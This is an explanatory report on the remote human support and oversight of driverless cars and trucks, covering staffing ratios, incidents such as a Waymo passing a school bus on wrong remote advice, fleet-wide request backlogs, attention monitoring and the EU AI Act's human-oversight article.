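Some companies now run vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat and support them from an office. In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies how their remote staff work. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how Aurora supports its driverless trucks. When a truck meets something unusual, such as an unexpected road closure, it sends a request for help to a specialist, who can give advice but cannot steer or brake. If nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the motorway.

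As of 17 February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Waymo told the senator that agents wait in a shared pool and answer one request at a time, on average within seconds, so each agent is not watching 43 cars. It also said that the car resolves most requests itself before an agent answers. China long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since relaxed the rule, according to a second-hand account in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

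A staffing ratio is hard to interpret unless we know how often the cars need remote help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose this. Markey has since called for a federal investigation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Remote staff also see the road with a delay. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. At 35 mph, a car travels about four metres in 250 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. Advice can probably tolerate longer delays, because the car keeps driving itself and can reject a suggestion that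 no longer fits.

A car can still follow bad advice. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car asked a remote agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still extended. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account.

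Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence contributed to the mistake. The agent was in Michigan, so the use of overseas staff does not explain it, and a delay of a fraction of a second is an unlikely cause because the car was standing still. The case resembles the poor corrections given to robot arms, but here the human signal replaced a correct decision with a wrong one on a public road.

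Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Electrek (2026) reports three crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, one drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that in both cases a safety monitor was in the car and had asked for help, and no passengers were on board. The third crash was in Houston. The speed limit probably reduced the damage. The crash rate is unknown because Tesla has not said how often its staff drive remotely.

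### When every car asks at once

One person can support many machines only if the machines need help at different times. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out. The cars can treat such junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo (2025) reported that a spike in these requests created a backlog and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

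A queue can form quickly. If 70 agents need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 a minute, which is enough when 100 arrive each minute. If a power cut raises the number to 200, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an agent. The 30 seconds and the request rates are assumptions, since Waymo has published neither.

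Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to set rules for remote assistance.

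The *Physical AI* survey's idea of one person watching several robots faces the same difficulty. Robots running the same software tend to fail in the same situations, so average demand for supervision is a poor guide to how many supervisors a fleet needs.

### What can help

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that tracked the driver's gaze. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB considered this a first step towards fixing the lack of oversight, but gave no figures on whether drivers became more attentive.

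In the last three minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. A gaze camera set to chime after three seconds would have given about seven warnings. The chime during the final glance would have come three seconds before impact, leaving only about one second to start braking in time. The earlier warnings would probably have mattered more, because they could have made the operator put the phone away or alerted a supervisor. A gaze camera also can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention to it.

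Hazard alerts work only if they come early enough. In Volvo's simulation, the collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, compared with 0.2 seconds for Uber's alert. Volvo's warning would have left the operator about half a second to begin full braking, too little time for most people who are looking elsewhere. Volvo's automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and did not depend on the operator.

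Companies could also plant test events so that supervisors meet problems more often than the system produces them. Suppose a car meets one real hazard every 100 hours and the company adds nine harmless tests in that time. The supervisor then has something to catch every ten hours on average. If this brought the share of missed hazards back from 50 to 5 per cent, accidents would fall from one every 200 hours to one every 2,000. The tests would also show how many hazards people miss, which companies otherwise learn only from accidents.

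Planted events have not been proven to restore attention this much. Uber had trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, but this did not keep the Tempe operator watching months later. Tests during normal work would be easier to arrange for remote staff, who could be sent recorded cases mixed in with their real requests. Waymo already trains its agents with recordings of real events and checks samples of their work afterwards.

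Limits on working hours address fatigue, not complacency. Uber cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from 10 hours to 4 per shift, with a break after 2. This is sensible, but it would not have prevented the Tempe collision, because the operator had been driving for about 45 minutes and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. Practice varies widely for remote staff. The companies' replies describe 12-hour shifts at Aurora, about 7.5 hours of active work at Tesla, and a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles. None of the replies includes error rates by time on shift.

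The strongest evidence favors machines that can make themselves safe without waiting for a person. The Volvo simulation and the tests with a dummy support this for emergency braking. Uber also simulated the collision with its updated software, which classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is weaker evidence, because Uber ran the simulation itself and had changed the software after learning what went wrong.

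In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked by itself but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services afterwards. Only the car could act quickly enough before the collision.

But stopping is not always safe. A car that halts in a junction during a power cut can block traffic, and a truck on a motorway has to reach a suitable place before stopping. Automatic safeguards also make mistakes, as the Atari blocker did when it replaced its human overseer. They are most useful as an additional layer, while a person handles problems that leave enough time to think.

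### Human oversight as a legal duty

In 2019, the NTSB recommended requiring companies in the United States to submit a safety assessment before testing automated cars on public roads, including a plan for keeping operators attentive. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had sent an assessment to the federal road safety agency, while 62 had a permit to test in California alone. In 2026, Markey's office still found no federal standards for remote assistance.

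The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Its wording is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. A provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

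- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

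The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments from 2026, did not change the wording of Article 14. The article contains no starting date; the Act's final provisions determine when it applies.

Automation bias and automation complacency overlap, but the difference affects what the law can achieve. A doctor who accepts a program's wrong diagnosis shows automation bias, while a driver who stops watching the road shows complacency. Article 14 covers both to some extent, because it also requires that people be able to monitor the system. But it sets no maximum for missed hazards, no minimum time for a takeover and no limit on how many systems one person may supervise. Making people aware of the problem is also a weak remedy. Uber's operators had learned about the limits of their system, and the company had told them to keep their hands near the wheel.

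Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act mentions, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found no explanation for this in the records of how the law came about. They also argue that the causes of automation bias do not match the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. In Tempe, the late alert was a design problem, while the missing second operator and the unwatched videos were problems of daily management. Uber controlled all of these, but under the AI Act they could fall to two different companies, in which case neither could prevent such an accident without the other's cooperation.
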